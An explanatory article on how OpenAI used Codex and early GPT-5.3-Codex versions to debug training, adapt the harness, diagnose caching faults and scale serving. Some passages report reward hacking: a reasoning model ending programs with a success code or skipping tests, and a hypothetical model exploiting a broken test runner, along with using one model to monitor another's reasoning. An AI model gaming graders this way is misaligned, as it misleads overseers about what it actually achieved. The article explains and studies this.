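# How OpenAI used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to build GPT-5.3-Codex

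## What did OpenAI say GPT-5.3-Codex did, and which version did what?

GPT-5.3-Codex is a large language model for programming and other work on a computer. OpenAI released it on 5 February 2026. The launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), calls it "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". It says the team that makes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, "used early versions to debug its own training", manage the model's deployment and diagnose test results, and that the speed-up astonished the people involved. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said that using 5.3-Codex had made it faster to ship 5.3-Codex.

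A tool can be "instrumental" in a job while people do most of it, and OpenAI did not say what share of the work the model did. Some headlines overstated the claim by saying Codex was building itself. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) pointed out the same day that OpenAI had made no such claim, and that the uses it described resembled what some other software firms already do. The news site The Decoder, whose headline said the model helped build itself, repeated the line about early versions but none of the tasks behind it. Those tasks appear further down the launch post, and they support the summary less firmly than one would expect, partly because of the name "Codex".

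### The model, the product and the harness

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words, each coded as a number) and produces more tokens one at a time. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine which tokens it produces. A model cannot open a file or run a program without surrounding software, which engineers call the harness.

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, published two weeks before the launch, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) explained how the Codex harness works. In one of Bolin's examples, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness builds a prompt from the request, model-specific instructions, a list of available tools, and a description of the working folder and current permissions, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a closing message or a tool call, such as a command to print the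 README. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before a closing message ends the turn and returns control to the user. A model that works towards a goal in such a loop is an agent.

"Codex" is the name of a product, which Bolin defines as "a suite of software agent offerings". It includes a terminal program, a cloud service and a code editor extension, and a desktop app followed in the first week of February. The model inside the product changes over time. From 18 December 2025 the newest was GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025) describes as a version of the general model GPT-5.2 adapted for agentic coding. GPT-5.3-Codex followed seven weeks later. Users of the terminal program can also change the model easily, since they can point the program at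 any server that offers the right interface. So when someone at OpenAI says that Codex found a bug, we can't tell from that alone which model it was running. It could have been GPT-5.2-Codex for one job and an unreleased copy of GPT-5.3-Codex for the next.

In its launch post, OpenAI sometimes uses "Codex" to mean the product and sometimes almost as a synonym for the new model. When the company marvels at how much Codex sped up "its own development", a reader cannot tell which it means.

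### How training yields early versions

Developers usually make a coding model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous quantity of text, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model predicts each next token better. OpenAI says little about this text. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), for instance, repeats OpenAI's standard statement that the datasets are diverse and include publicly available material from the internet.

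The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Programming suits this method because a computer can do the scoring. According to The AI Engineer's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the reward for codex-1, an earlier model that OpenAI derived from its reasoning model o3, depended on whether a project's tests passed when the code ran. OpenAI later made GPT-5-Codex by training GPT-5 further on realistic engineering work. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* lists building whole projects, debugging, large-scale restructuring and code review among the tasks.

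Reinforcement learning can also teach narrow habits. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, gives an example. Codex models were more likely to attempt something destructive when they came across edits that a user had made while they were working. OpenAI therefore added a simulated user to the training tasks, which made conflicting edits as the model worked, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits in place. Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, described another case in an interview, Every's *Transcript*. Users complained that Codex lost too much when it condensed a long conversation to make room for more. The researchers made condensing part of the training, and after that the harness had much less to do. OpenAI disclosed little else about how it trained GPT-5.3-Codex. Its launch post named the hardware, NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 systems,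 but didn't say how long the training run lasted or which model it started from.

A training run is a long computation spread over many chips, and chips sometimes fail. Engineers therefore save a copy of the model's weights at intervals, called a checkpoint, so they can restart from the latest one instead of from the beginning. Each checkpoint is also a working model, though usually weaker than the final one. While the run continues, engineers can load a checkpoint onto other chips, connect it to a harness and give it tasks.

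In a hypothetical ten-week training run, engineers save a copy of the model at the end of week six. In week seven, that copy searches the run's logs for the cause of a fault. An engineer reads the finding, agrees with it and corrects a setting. The model that emerges in week ten is different from what it would otherwise have been, partly because of the copy's work. The copy's own weights have not changed since it was saved, and its output affected the later model only through the engineer's correction.

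A model can help to create "itself" in the sense that an earlier version works on the training or release of a later one with the same name. This fits OpenAI's fuller description later in the launch post, where it says staff worked with the earlier versions "to improve training and support the deployment of later versions". We can call this practice self-use, meaning a developer's use of a model to help build, test or run that model or its successors. Self-use requires far less of the model than recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI that is in turn better at building AI. In its full form, recursive self-improvement happens without people directing each step.

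Usable copies of GPT-5.3-Codex existed before the launch. Two outside organisations, the security firm Irregular and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, each tested what OpenAI calls a "near-final, representative version". Irregular ran its copy inside the Codex terminal program for up to 1,000 turns on each challenge, so a pre-release version could sustain long jobs in the ordinary harness. Because both organisations tested a late version, their tests don't measure how good the model was halfway through training, when help with debugging would have mattered more.

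### Deployment, evaluation and alpha testing

OpenAI's summary also covers deployment and the diagnosis of tests. Deployment means making a model available to users and keeping the service fast and reliable. The newsletter Engineering Leadership, drawing on a talk with the head of Codex, describes some of the work involved. One layer of software connects the graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the computation, to the systems that run the models. Another is the interface through which Codex sends its requests. A third checks who the user is, tracks usage and passes along requests and responses. Engineers are on call in case any of it breaks.

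An evaluation is a test with a defined scoring rule. In Monorepo-Bench, one of the evaluations in the OpenAI system card, the model receives a large internal code repository as it was before a particular change, along with a description of the change, and edits the files. The attempt succeeds only if it passes every hidden test for that task. Alpha testing is looser, in that a limited group uses the model for its own work before release and the developer has to work out from the records how well the model performed.

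### The tasks and the models OpenAI named

The launch post has six paragraphs under the heading "How we used Codex to train and deploy GPT‑5.3‑Codex". The table below lists the tasks they describe. OpenAI did not always state the stage, so "by context" marks a stage inferred from the surrounding sentences.

| Who | Task | Stage | Model named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research team | Monitor and debug the training run | Training | Codex |
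| Research team | Track patterns over the course of training | Training | Codex |
| Research team | Analyse the quality of interactions | Training, by context | Codex |
| Research team | Propose fixes | Training, by context | Codex |
| Research team | Build applications that show researchers how the model's behaviour differs from that of earlier models | Training, by context | Codex |
| Engineering team | Optimise the harness and adapt it to the new model | Before release, by context | Codex |
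| Engineering team | Find context rendering bugs | After users met odd faults; no date | Codex |
| Engineering team | Find the cause of low cache hit rates | After users met odd faults; no date | Codex |
| Engineering team | Scale GPU clusters as traffic surges and keep response times stable | Launch | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| One researcher | Write simple classifiers, run them over all session logs and report how much the model got done per turn | Alpha testing | GPT-5.3-Codex |
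| One data scientist | Build new data pipelines and richer charts | Alpha testing | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| One data scientist | Summarise thousands of data points | Alpha testing | Codex |

Context rendering bugs are presumably mistakes in how the harness lays out the prompt. The cache hit rate is the share of prompt tokens for which the service can reuse processing from an earlier request. When it drops, answers take more computation.

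In the last column, nine of the twelve rows have only "Codex" and three have "GPT-5.3-Codex". None has "early version". OpenAI used that phrase in its opening summary and in a general sentence at the start of the section, but never about a particular job.

The gap matters most for the training run, where "creating itself" would have its strongest meaning. The research team used "Codex" to watch and debug the run. That could mean GPT-5.2-Codex, which was already released, an early version of the new model, or the older model at first and the newer one later. If Codex watched the run from its first day, an older model probably did part of the work, since the run would not yet have produced an improved one.

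Codex was also helping to train Codex models before GPT-5.3-Codex came out. In a late 2025 interview published by Fanatical Futurist (2025), OpenAI's Alexander Embiricos said that Codex was "writing a lot of the research harness for its own training runs". (A research harness is the software around training experiments, not the software around the product.) OpenAI was then experimenting with having Codex monitor those runs. Yet OpenAI calls GPT-5.3-Codex the first model to be instrumental in its own creation. OpenAI did not say what had changed, though it may have been the amount of help or the use of the model's own early versions.

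In the Every interview, Andrew Ambrosino, who works on the Codex desktop app, said that researchers started using the app when it barely worked and now do everything with it. Sottiaux added that this included training the new model, whose name is garbled in the transcript as "O3 Codex". This is good evidence that OpenAI's researchers used the app to help train GPT-5.3-Codex, but it doesn't show which model the app was running.

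It is unclear whether the deployment work happened early enough to count as helping to build the model. Scaling GPU clusters is the only deployment task for which OpenAI named the new model, and it said this happened "throughout the launch", when the model was finished or nearly finished. A finished model that helps run its own service is an example of self-use, but it isn't helping to create itself. The harness and caching work was prompted at least partly by faults that affected "users", who might have been alpha testers or paying customers.

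The alpha-testing tasks fit OpenAI's summary best. Alpha testing comes before release, so the version of GPT-5.3-Codex that wrote the classifiers and built the data pipelines was a pre-release one, which counts as early if a nearly complete model can be called early. The match is still imperfect, because the summary includes diagnosing "evaluations" and both jobs dealt with records of people using the model. None of the twelve tasks involved diagnosing a score on an evaluation like Monorepo-Bench. The closest are the applications for comparing the new model's behaviour with that of its predecessors.

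The summary may still be true. The Codex team knows which model it was running, and people who write launch posts seldom track version numbers carefully. But we have only OpenAI's word that early versions debugged the training, because the examples beneath that claim neither confirm nor contradict it.

The kind of work GPT-5.3-Codex did is easier to establish than which version did it. OpenAI's later post *Research acceleration* (2026) adopts a scheme by the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research and development into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Nearly all the tasks in the table belong to the build, run and analyse phases, though the proposed fixes might count as design. None of the tasks belongs to the decide phase, which covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.

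### What the launch post leaves out

OpenAI did not report how many hours Codex saved, how many fixes staff accepted, its error rates, what permissions the model had, or how the results compared with the same work done without it. OpenAI said it was offering examples because there were too many uses to list. It chose the examples itself, and all of them ended well.

OpenAI's post says Codex summarised the alpha-testing data "in under three minutes". It doesn't say how long the data scientist would have needed alone, or whether anyone checked the summary against the data. The post's other speed figure, 25 per cent, is how much faster the model runs for users, not how much Codex sped up its own development. OpenAI credited that gain to better infrastructure and a better inference stack, the software that runs the trained model.

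OpenAI wrote that the model "proposed" fixes, but did not say how many it proposed or how many engineers adopted. The sentence in the post would be true whether engineers adopted forty of fifty proposed fixes or only two, though the model would be much less useful in the second case. OpenAI also did not mention false alarms, which take up researchers' time during a training run, or wrong corrections, which might damage the run.

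Permissions matter because the same phrase can cover very different degrees of control. "Dynamically scaling GPU clusters" could mean that the model issued commands to live machines on its own authority, recommended changes for an engineer to approve, or wrote a script that did the scaling. According to the OpenAI system card, Codex by default runs for customers in a sandbox without network access and may edit only the files in its workspace. OpenAI did not say whether its own staff worked under the same limits, but a quotation that the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) posted the day after the launch suggests that at least one of them gave Codex wide access. In it, Karel D'Oosterlinck, a researcher at OpenAI, describes Codex searching the company's Slack channels for relevant discussions, fetching experimental code that colleagues mention there, and then setting up an experiment and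 choosing many of its settings.

The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison. OpenAI reported no trial in which engineers worked on the same faults without the early version, or with GPT-5.2-Codex instead, which would help show how much the early version contributed. The post's claim of "powerful acceleration" therefore rests on the judgement of the people who did the work.

OpenAI could produce figures of this sort. In a December 2025 talk, Romain Huet said that more than 92 per cent of technical staff used Codex and that engineers who used it merged about 70 per cent more code changes, according to a summary on OpenAI's forum. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published seven months after the launch, gave success rates for the tasks that researchers gave to agents and showed how often people had to step in. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight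 hours had needed at least one intervention.

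## How can a model help debug its own training run?

OpenAI described what Codex did for the training run in two sentences of its launch post. It first wrote that its researchers had Codex "monitor and debug the training run" behind the new model. It then listed other kinds of help that went "beyond debugging infrastructure problems". That wording implies that the debugging was mostly about infrastructure, meaning the machines and software that carry out the training. The other kinds of help had more to do with whether the model was learning the right things.

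### The tasks OpenAI listed

Monitoring a run means watching measurements such as speed, error counts and average score for anything that looks wrong, and debugging means finding the cause. Much of the evidence is text, such as log files, settings and source code, which an agent can search with the same terminal commands it uses on any software project.

Codex also helped track patterns "throughout the course of training", though OpenAI gave no examples. Such patterns might include answers getting longer every week, or progress stalling in one programming language while the others improve. These patterns don't trigger an alert because nothing has broken, so someone has to think to look for them.

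The "deep analysis on interaction quality" presumably concerned how well the model works with a person rather than whether its code runs. In the Every interview, Sottiaux, the head of Codex, gave an example of poor interaction. If the researchers push too hard on following instructions, the model can take single words too literally and copy a typo from his request into the file. A grader that only runs tests could miss this, since code with a misspelt name may still work. Latent Space, a podcast that interviewed two guests about training Codex models, described personality, communication and planning as being as important as raw capability in getting developers to trust a model.

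OpenAI did not say what problems Codex's proposed fixes were meant to solve. They appear in the post right after the discussion of interaction quality, so some may have concerned the model's behaviour rather than the run's software. An engineer can repair a crashing program by editing its code, but making a model less literal usually takes new training tasks or different rewards.

Finally, Codex built applications that let "human researchers" see how the model's behaviour differed from that of prior models. One such application might be a web page that gives two models the same tasks, shows their work side by side and picks out the tasks where they differ most. A researcher could build that without help, but might never find the time. The researchers still had to judge what they saw.

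### How training runs go wrong

A reinforcement learning run for a coding model has several parts that run at once. One group of chips, the workers, runs the current model on tasks. Each attempt takes place in an environment, typically an isolated copy of a code project with its tools installed. A grader, such as a set of tests, gives the attempt a score, or reward. Another group of chips, the trainer, uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights and sends the new weights to the workers.

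In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times and the trainer compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage of an attempt = its reward − average reward of the group

The trainer then makes actions more likely if they came from attempts with a positive advantage, and less likely if the advantage was negative. If every attempt gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. OpenAI has not said which method it used for GPT-5.3-Codex, but any method of this family needs every part to work, and a fault in one part often causes symptoms in another.

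Hardware failures are the easiest faults to diagnose. When a chip or network link fails, the run halts and an error message usually identifies the machine. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of pretraining on up to 16,000 GPUs, and attributed about 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, because automated systems handled the rest. A language model therefore has little to add when a chip dies, and would be more useful for the few failures that the existing scripts can't handle.

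A stalled worker is harder to spot because it may produce no error. Meta found that a single slow machine could hold up thousands of others. In reinforcement learning, stalling can also distort what the model learns. If long attempts keep timing out and never reach the trainer, the model learns mainly from short, easy tasks. The visible signs are a drop in the number of completed attempts and in their average length.

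When a task environment breaks, for instance because a software package is missing, every attempt at the task fails whatever the model does. Its reward drops to zero, and the same error message fills the logs. By the formula above, the model learns nothing from these attempts, so the main loss is computing time. An environment that breaks only occasionally does more harm because it penalises good work at random.

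When a grader rewards the wrong thing, reward tends to rise. OpenAI had seen this before GPT-5.3-Codex. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model that found two tricks while training on programming tasks. One was to end the program with a success code before all the tests had run, and the other was to raise an exception that made the test software skip them. Baker and colleagues used a second language model to read the first one's reasoning, which often stated its plan openly. This is an early documented case of one model helping people monitor another's training.

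A bad reward can also cause problems gradually. Some of OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins far too often, which the company traced to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* quotes the company's admission that it had "unknowingly" given high rewards for metaphors with creatures in them. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, GPT-5.5 never launched with "Nerdy" but used the words even more than GPT-5.4 had. When OpenAI searched the example answers it had used to train GPT-5.5, it found many goblins and gremlins there too, along with too many raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data. A chart of average reward would not have exposed this fault, because the model was doing what the reward encouraged, so a person or an agent had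 to read the output to find it.

The remaining fault is an unstable update, in which the trainer changes the weights so much that performance suddenly collapses. In *PaLM*, Chowdhery, Narang, Devlin and colleagues (2022) reported that the prediction error of Google's largest model jumped about twenty times during pretraining. The cause was apparently a combination of particular data and a particular state of the model, because the error did not jump when they trained on the same batches of text from a different checkpoint. They went back about 100 steps and skipped a few hundred batches, which worked even though they never fully explained the problem.

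### An illustration: the reward jumps overnight

In a hypothetical example, a coding model is in its fourth week of reinforcement learning on three kinds of task. Its average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises overnight from 0.42 at 10 p.m. to 0.525 by 8 a.m., a larger gain than in the whole previous week. An agent monitoring the run flags the jump and starts looking for the cause.

If the average score rises during a run, the model may have improved at programming, or a grader may have started passing work it should fail. The run may also be drawing more easy tasks than before, which would raise the average even if the model had not changed.

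The agent checks the mix of tasks first, because it can do this using only the logs. The overall average reward is the average of the mean rewards for each kind of task, weighted by that kind's share of the attempts.

| Task | Share, 10 p.m. | Share, 8 a.m. | Mean reward, 10 p.m. | Mean reward, 8 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 50% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Building features | 30% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
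| Small edits | 20% | 30% | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The mix has shifted towards small edits, which are easy, but the shift explains almost none of the jump. If the shares had stayed as they were at 10 p.m., the average would still have reached 0.52 (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.65). The agent therefore looks at bug fixing next.

The mean reward jumped from 0.40 to 0.50 within minutes of 11 p.m., then climbed gradually to 0.60. The timing is suspicious because learning seldom produces such an abrupt jump. The agent searches the record of code changes and finds that an engineer updated the test runner for bug-fixing tasks at 11 p.m.

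It then regrades 200 recent bug-fixing attempts, 120 of which had passed, with the old test runner, and only 64 pass. In each of the 56 that no longer pass, the model's code ended the test process before any test had run, and the new runner counts a process that ends without an error as a success. Before the update, about 20 in every 200 attempts had ended this way by accident and failed. The update made such attempts pass, which explains the sudden step, and training then made them more common, which explains the climb.

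The morning's tasks might have been harder than those of the evening before, so the agent runs the 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. checkpoints on the same 200 tasks and grades both with the old runner. The earlier model solves 81 and the later one 65, so the model got worse at fixing bugs overnight even though its reward rose.

The agent proposes to restore the old runner, go back to the last checkpoint saved before 11 p.m., and pass an attempt only if every expected test reports a result. An engineer now has to decide whether to accept the whole proposal, which would throw away nine hours of computing on thousands of chips. The engineer could instead repair the grader and continue from the 8 a.m. weights, in the hope that further training will remove the bad habit.

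OpenAI said in its post that Codex monitored and debugged the run and proposed fixes. The steps in between are assumptions in this example. OpenAI did not say that Codex compared rival explanations, regraded old attempts or ran experiments on saved checkpoints, though the company does have an evaluation for this kind of diagnosis, OpenAI-Proof Q&A. The fault is also assumed, and if most of the debugging concerned infrastructure, the real faults were probably more routine.

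It is also an assumption that an engineer makes the decision, though the word "proposed" suggests it. In an interview with Software Engineering Daily (2026), released the month before the launch, Sottiaux gave a reason to leave such decisions to a person. He said that writing code is easy to do in a sandbox, but an agent that handles deployment or is on call for a service has to act in ways that carry "a lot of risk", and how to do that safely was still an open question. He was not talking about training runs, but an agent that can restart one could waste a lot of computing time with a single wrong command.

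### What the Codex team has said

Interviews with the team show that this kind of work was routine by early 2026, but they give few details of the run itself. Researchers who adopted the Codex app early did so by connecting it to their "dev boxes" (machines set aside for development), a setup Ambrosino described to Every as a "crazy hack" at the time. Sottiaux added that the heaviest users of Codex at OpenAI are the people who build Codex and the models. Ed Bayes, a designer on the team, told Software Engineering Daily that staff get immediate access to the models they are building. That fits OpenAI's claim about early versions, but Bayes was describing general working habits and named no model.

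Sottiaux also described an automation that runs several times a day. It picks a random file, looks for a subtle bug and fixes it. Most of the bugs it finds are latent, meaning they have not yet caused trouble. One was in constrained sampling, the part of the software that limits which tokens a model may produce, for example to keep its output in a required format. Sottiaux thought he would never have found such bugs himself. Unlike in the illustration, the agent has no symptom to start from, and it could in principle catch a faulty grader before the reward moved.

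Gergely (2026), in *How Codex is built*, reports that engineers often start a Codex thread during a meeting about Codex to see whether it produces anything useful. Sottiaux told him of a further development in January 2026, the month before the launch, which Gergely described as Codex debugging itself, "or at least systems that power it". His qualification is fair for most of the work in this area, because an agent that finds a broken test runner has debugged a program that helps to produce a model, without looking inside the model's weights.

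The practice dates back to the start of Codex. In October 2026 Dan Shipper of Every published "How Codex Happened", a history based on interviews with six people central to the project. A Chinese summary, 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), recounts that Tibo Sottiaux had spent most of his career building infrastructure for researchers at DeepMind and then OpenAI. In December 2024 he started work on coding agents to help OpenAI write infrastructure and do research faster. His team trained internal agents on the company's own code repository, and researchers used them every day, so the team quickly heard about problems. Sottiaux would not tell Shipper which training techniques the team had used.

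This history makes OpenAI's claim more plausible. The agents had practised on the code that OpenAI's researchers work with, which presumably includes training code. Late in 2025, Alexander Embiricos was still describing Codex's monitoring of training runs as an experiment. A couple of months later, the launch post reported that the research team had used Codex this way for a release. But unlike the PaLM report, the post doesn't follow a single fault from first symptom to repair, so outsiders can't judge how hard the problems were.

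### Repairing a run and designing one

Repairing a training run means getting it to do what its designers intended, while designing one means choosing which behaviour to reward, which tasks and data to use and in what proportions, and which algorithm to use to update the weights from the rewards. In the illustration, restoring the test runner is a repair. If the agent had suggested doubling the share of feature-building tasks because it noticed the model was weak at them, it would have been helping with the design.

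In the launch post, OpenAI credits Codex with repairs but doesn't mention it choosing the run's goals, data or algorithm. OpenAI also writes that early versions helped "improve training" and that Codex "proposed fixes". Those phrases could include some design work, but nothing in the post shows that Codex did any.

People made the design decisions that team members have described. Sottiaux told Dev Interrupted, a software engineering podcast, that because OpenAI builds both the model and the harness, his team can choose where to solve a problem. The team leaves some problems out of the harness and trains a new model to solve them instead, expecting the ability to arrive three or six months later. One such problem was condensing long conversations, which the harness had done with a hand-written rule. Once the team had trained the model to do it, the agent could work through about 20 context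 windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) without losing track. An agent could have discovered that the old rule worked badly, but deciding to devote part of a training run to the problem required judgment about what was worth improving and what could wait.

Elsewhere at OpenAI, Codex was already making some smaller design choices. In the account that Willison quoted, it chose the hyperparameters for D'Oosterlinck's experiment. These are settings that people normally fix before training, such as how much each update may change the weights. Codex also wrote him extensive notes that linked to the source of each piece of information, so he could check the basis for its choices. But this was D'Oosterlinck's own experiment, and he did not say that Codex chose settings for the GPT-5.3-Codex run.

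Repairs and design choices also affect the model differently. If Codex prevents a week of stalled workers, OpenAI gets much the same model a week sooner. A better choice of tasks or rewards can produce a better model from the same computing time, while a worse one can do lasting harm that is hard to see, as happened with the goblins. Some repairs also affect what the model learns. The broken test runner in the illustration was a software bug, but it determined what the model was learning for nine hours.

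## How did Codex help to run the service it is part of?

OpenAI also said Codex did four jobs for the service people use to access the model: adapting the harness to GPT-5.3-Codex, finding context rendering bugs, finding the cause of low cache hit rates, and scaling the GPU clusters as traffic rose. The launch post covers these in three sentences and gives no figures, but OpenAI has described the systems involved in some detail elsewhere. We can therefore explain what each job involves and roughly how much a fix helps, even where we don't know which fault Codex found.

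An API layer connects the harness, which usually runs on the user's machine, to the GPUs that run the model. According to ByteByteGo's *How ChatGPT Optimizes its Agent Loop*, which draws on interviews with OpenAI engineers, this layer runs on ordinary processors, checks each request and converts it into tokens.

### Adapting the harness to a new model

Most of the harness is the same for every model, but some parts suit how a particular model behaves. Bolin mentions that the Codex terminal program comes with instructions for particular models, including a file for GPT-5.2-Codex. The harness also contains tool descriptions, a limit on how long a conversation can grow before the software condenses it, and rules for handling failed tool calls.

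Suppose an older model tended to stop before it had finished, so engineers added an instruction to keep going. The newer model is more persistent, so with the same instruction it keeps working long after it should have asked the user a question. Someone then has to find the instruction responsible, reword it and test the new wording on a range of tasks. An agent can do much of this, since the instructions are text files and the tests are programs.

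OpenAI did not say what Codex changed in the harness for GPT-5.3-Codex, but an earlier change suggests what gains are possible. To edit a file in Codex, the model sends an editing tool a list of lines to remove and add. If the list contains a mistake, the harness prompts the model to try again. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) investigated complaints that Codex was getting worse and compared several versions of the terminal program. Version 0.45, which had an improved editing tool, did as well as earlier versions on several evaluations and used about 10 per cent fewer tokens.

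Some faults can be fixed in either the harness or the model. When an edit failed, the model occasionally deleted the whole file and rewrote it, which is dangerous if something interrupts it halfway. The Codex team planned to train future models not to do this and, in the meantime, to change the software within a week so that it limited risky sequences of edits.

Engineers have to run a model to tune a harness to it, so if they adapted the harness before release, they must have had an early version of GPT-5.3-Codex to test with. The model that edited the harness's code could still have been GPT-5.2-Codex.

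### Context rendering bugs

The context is everything the model receives in one call. The harness stores it as a list of labeled items, such as messages, tool calls and tool results. Rendering turns this list into the sequence of tokens that the model processes. According to Bolin, OpenAI's server puts a system message first, then the tool definitions and instructions, then the rest of the conversation. A rendering bug could therefore be in the harness or on the server.

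With a bug of this kind, the harness has the right information, but the model receives it incomplete, duplicated, in the wrong place or in an unfamiliar format. A model will accept almost any sequence of tokens, so no error message appears. The only symptom may be that the model behaves oddly, which fits OpenAI's remark that its engineers started looking when users ran into "strange edge cases".

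For example, a user might switch project folders during a conversation. Codex normally adds a message with the new location. If a bug drops that message, the model keeps looking in the old folder and tells the user that the files don't exist. The user will probably blame the model. To find the bug, an engineer or an agent could render the same conversation with this week's code and last month's, then look for the first token that differs.

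The Codex team made a similar comparison in October 2025. Tibo reports that they reviewed more than 100 changes to the API and its libraries, and compared the raw tokens that versions from several months had sent to the model. They found two extra newline characters around the section that lists the tools, and concluded that these were harmless. A bug in constrained sampling was more serious. It led to token sequences unlike those the model had learned from, and the model sometimes switched languages mid-sentence. One answer about a code project began in English and ended in Korean. The team estimated that the bug had affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions. The bug was in how the software handled the model's output rather than its context, but users could not tell the difference.

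Tibo writes that the investigation "would not have been possible" without Codex, which helped to redesign features, add measurements to obscure parts of the system, run evaluations and analyse data. A group of engineers spent a week thinking up possible causes and checking them one at a time. This was three months before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, so older models had already given the team the kind of help OpenAI described in February, when it reported that Codex had found rendering bugs.

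### Why a low cache hit rate is expensive

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so at every step it has to process the whole conversation again before producing a new token. For each token in the conversation, it calculates a set of numbers called key-value states, which it uses when processing later tokens.

The states for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts start with the same 50,000 tokens, the server can save the states for those tokens from the first call and reuse them in the second, which is called prompt caching. But if token 500 changes, the saved states are wrong from that token on, even if the 49,500 tokens after it are identical. OpenAI therefore reuses saved work only where the beginning of the new prompt, its prefix, exactly matches that of an earlier one.

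Agents benefit from caching more than most software because each prompt repeats the previous one and adds to it. If Codex needed 40 calls to fix a bug, starting with a prompt of 21,000 tokens and adding 2,000 tokens of commands and results at each step, the last prompt would have 99,000 tokens and the average would be 60,000. The model would receive 40 × 60,000 = 2.4 million prompt tokens, of which only 99,000 would be new. If the server reused everything it could, about 96 per cent of the 2.4 million would come from the cache.

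If a cached token costs a tenth as much as a fresh one, the cost of the job's input, measured in fresh tokens, is:

cost = fresh tokens + 0.1 × cached tokens

If 95 per cent of the prompt tokens come from the cache, the total is 0.12 million + 0.1 × 2.28 million, or about 0.35 million. At 40 per cent, it is 1.44 million + 0.1 × 0.96 million, or about 1.54 million, so the same job, with the same prompts and answers, costs 4.4 times as much. For the rate to fall from 95 to 40 per cent, a fault would have to spoil the match in about 23 of the 40 calls.

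This example uses the real discount for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* lists a price of $1.75 per million input tokens and $0.175 per million cached tokens, so the input would cost $0.61 at the higher hit rate and $2.69 at the lower one. The discount was smaller when OpenAI introduced prompt caching for models such as GPT-4o and o1-preview, with a cached token costing half as much as a fresh one. According to the company's current documentation, a cached token costs a tenth as much as a fresh one for most models from GPT-5.6 onwards, and a twentieth as much for four of the newest, including GPT-6.2 Astra. For all of these models, saving tokens to the cache costs at least 1.25 times the normal input price. The table applies each set of prices to the same job, assuming that the server saves every fresh token wherever there is a charge for saving.

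| Prices | Cost at 95% hit rate | Cost at 40% hit rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached tokens at half price (GPT-4o) | 1.26 million | 1.92 million | 1.5 |
| Cached tokens at a tenth (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 0.35 million | 1.54 million | 4.4 |
| A tenth, with a charge for saving (most models since GPT-5.6) | 0.38 million | 1.90 million | 5.0 |
| A twentieth, with a charge for saving (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 0.26 million | 1.85 million | 7.0 |

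These prices are for developers who pay by the token, and OpenAI's own costs may differ. Many people use Codex through a subscription, and OpenAI pays for their extra computing. Subscribers may still notice that answers take longer to start.

A rate of 95 per cent is realistic for an agent. In OpenAI's documentation, an example agent that only adds to its conversation gets above 90 per cent, while a program that grades unrelated conversations against a fixed set of rules gets about 70 per cent. The 40 per cent is an assumption because OpenAI did not report how low the rate for Codex fell.

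A fault can lower the rate without affecting the answers. For example, Bolin says that when Codex first supported tools from outside suppliers, the harness did not list them in a consistent order. According to ByteByteGo, it stored them in a hash map, a data structure that doesn't guarantee any order. The tools come near the start of the prompt, so whenever their order changed, the server had to process almost the whole conversation again. Codex still completed its tasks, so nobody would have reported a wrong answer. The fix is to list the tools in the same order every time.

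Users can also cause a miss by switching models, adding a tool or changing permissions halfway through a conversation. Where possible, the harness now records such changes in a new message at the end instead of changing the earlier text. Condensing a long conversation breaks the match too, though the shorter prompt may still save money overall. Even an unchanged prompt can result in a miss if the saved states have expired or the request has gone to a machine that doesn't have them.

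Rendering bugs can also cause caching faults. Two extra newlines do little damage if they appear in every request, because each prompt still matches the one before. If they appear in only some requests, the match breaks each time they appear or disappear.

An investigator could look for the cause of the cache misses by comparing the tokens of two successive requests from one conversation. If the later prompt changes anything in the earlier one, rather than only adding to it, the harness or the renderer caused the miss. If the earlier prompt is intact, the next things to check are routing and expiry. An agent with access to the logs could compare thousands of pairs and sort the misses by cause. OpenAI has not said whether Codex worked this way, which cause it found, or how much the hit rate recovered.

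### Scaling GPU clusters during the launch

OpenAI says GPT-5.3-Codex helped scale its GPU clusters, adding and removing copies of the model to keep up with demand, while "keeping latency stable" (latency is the delay that users experience). Each copy runs on a group of GPUs and can handle a limited number of requests at once. If that limit is 50, the service needs 120 copies for 6,000 simultaneous requests and 180 for 9,000. Until the extra 60 are running, some people have to wait. When traffic drops, the spare copies occupy chips that could be used for something else.

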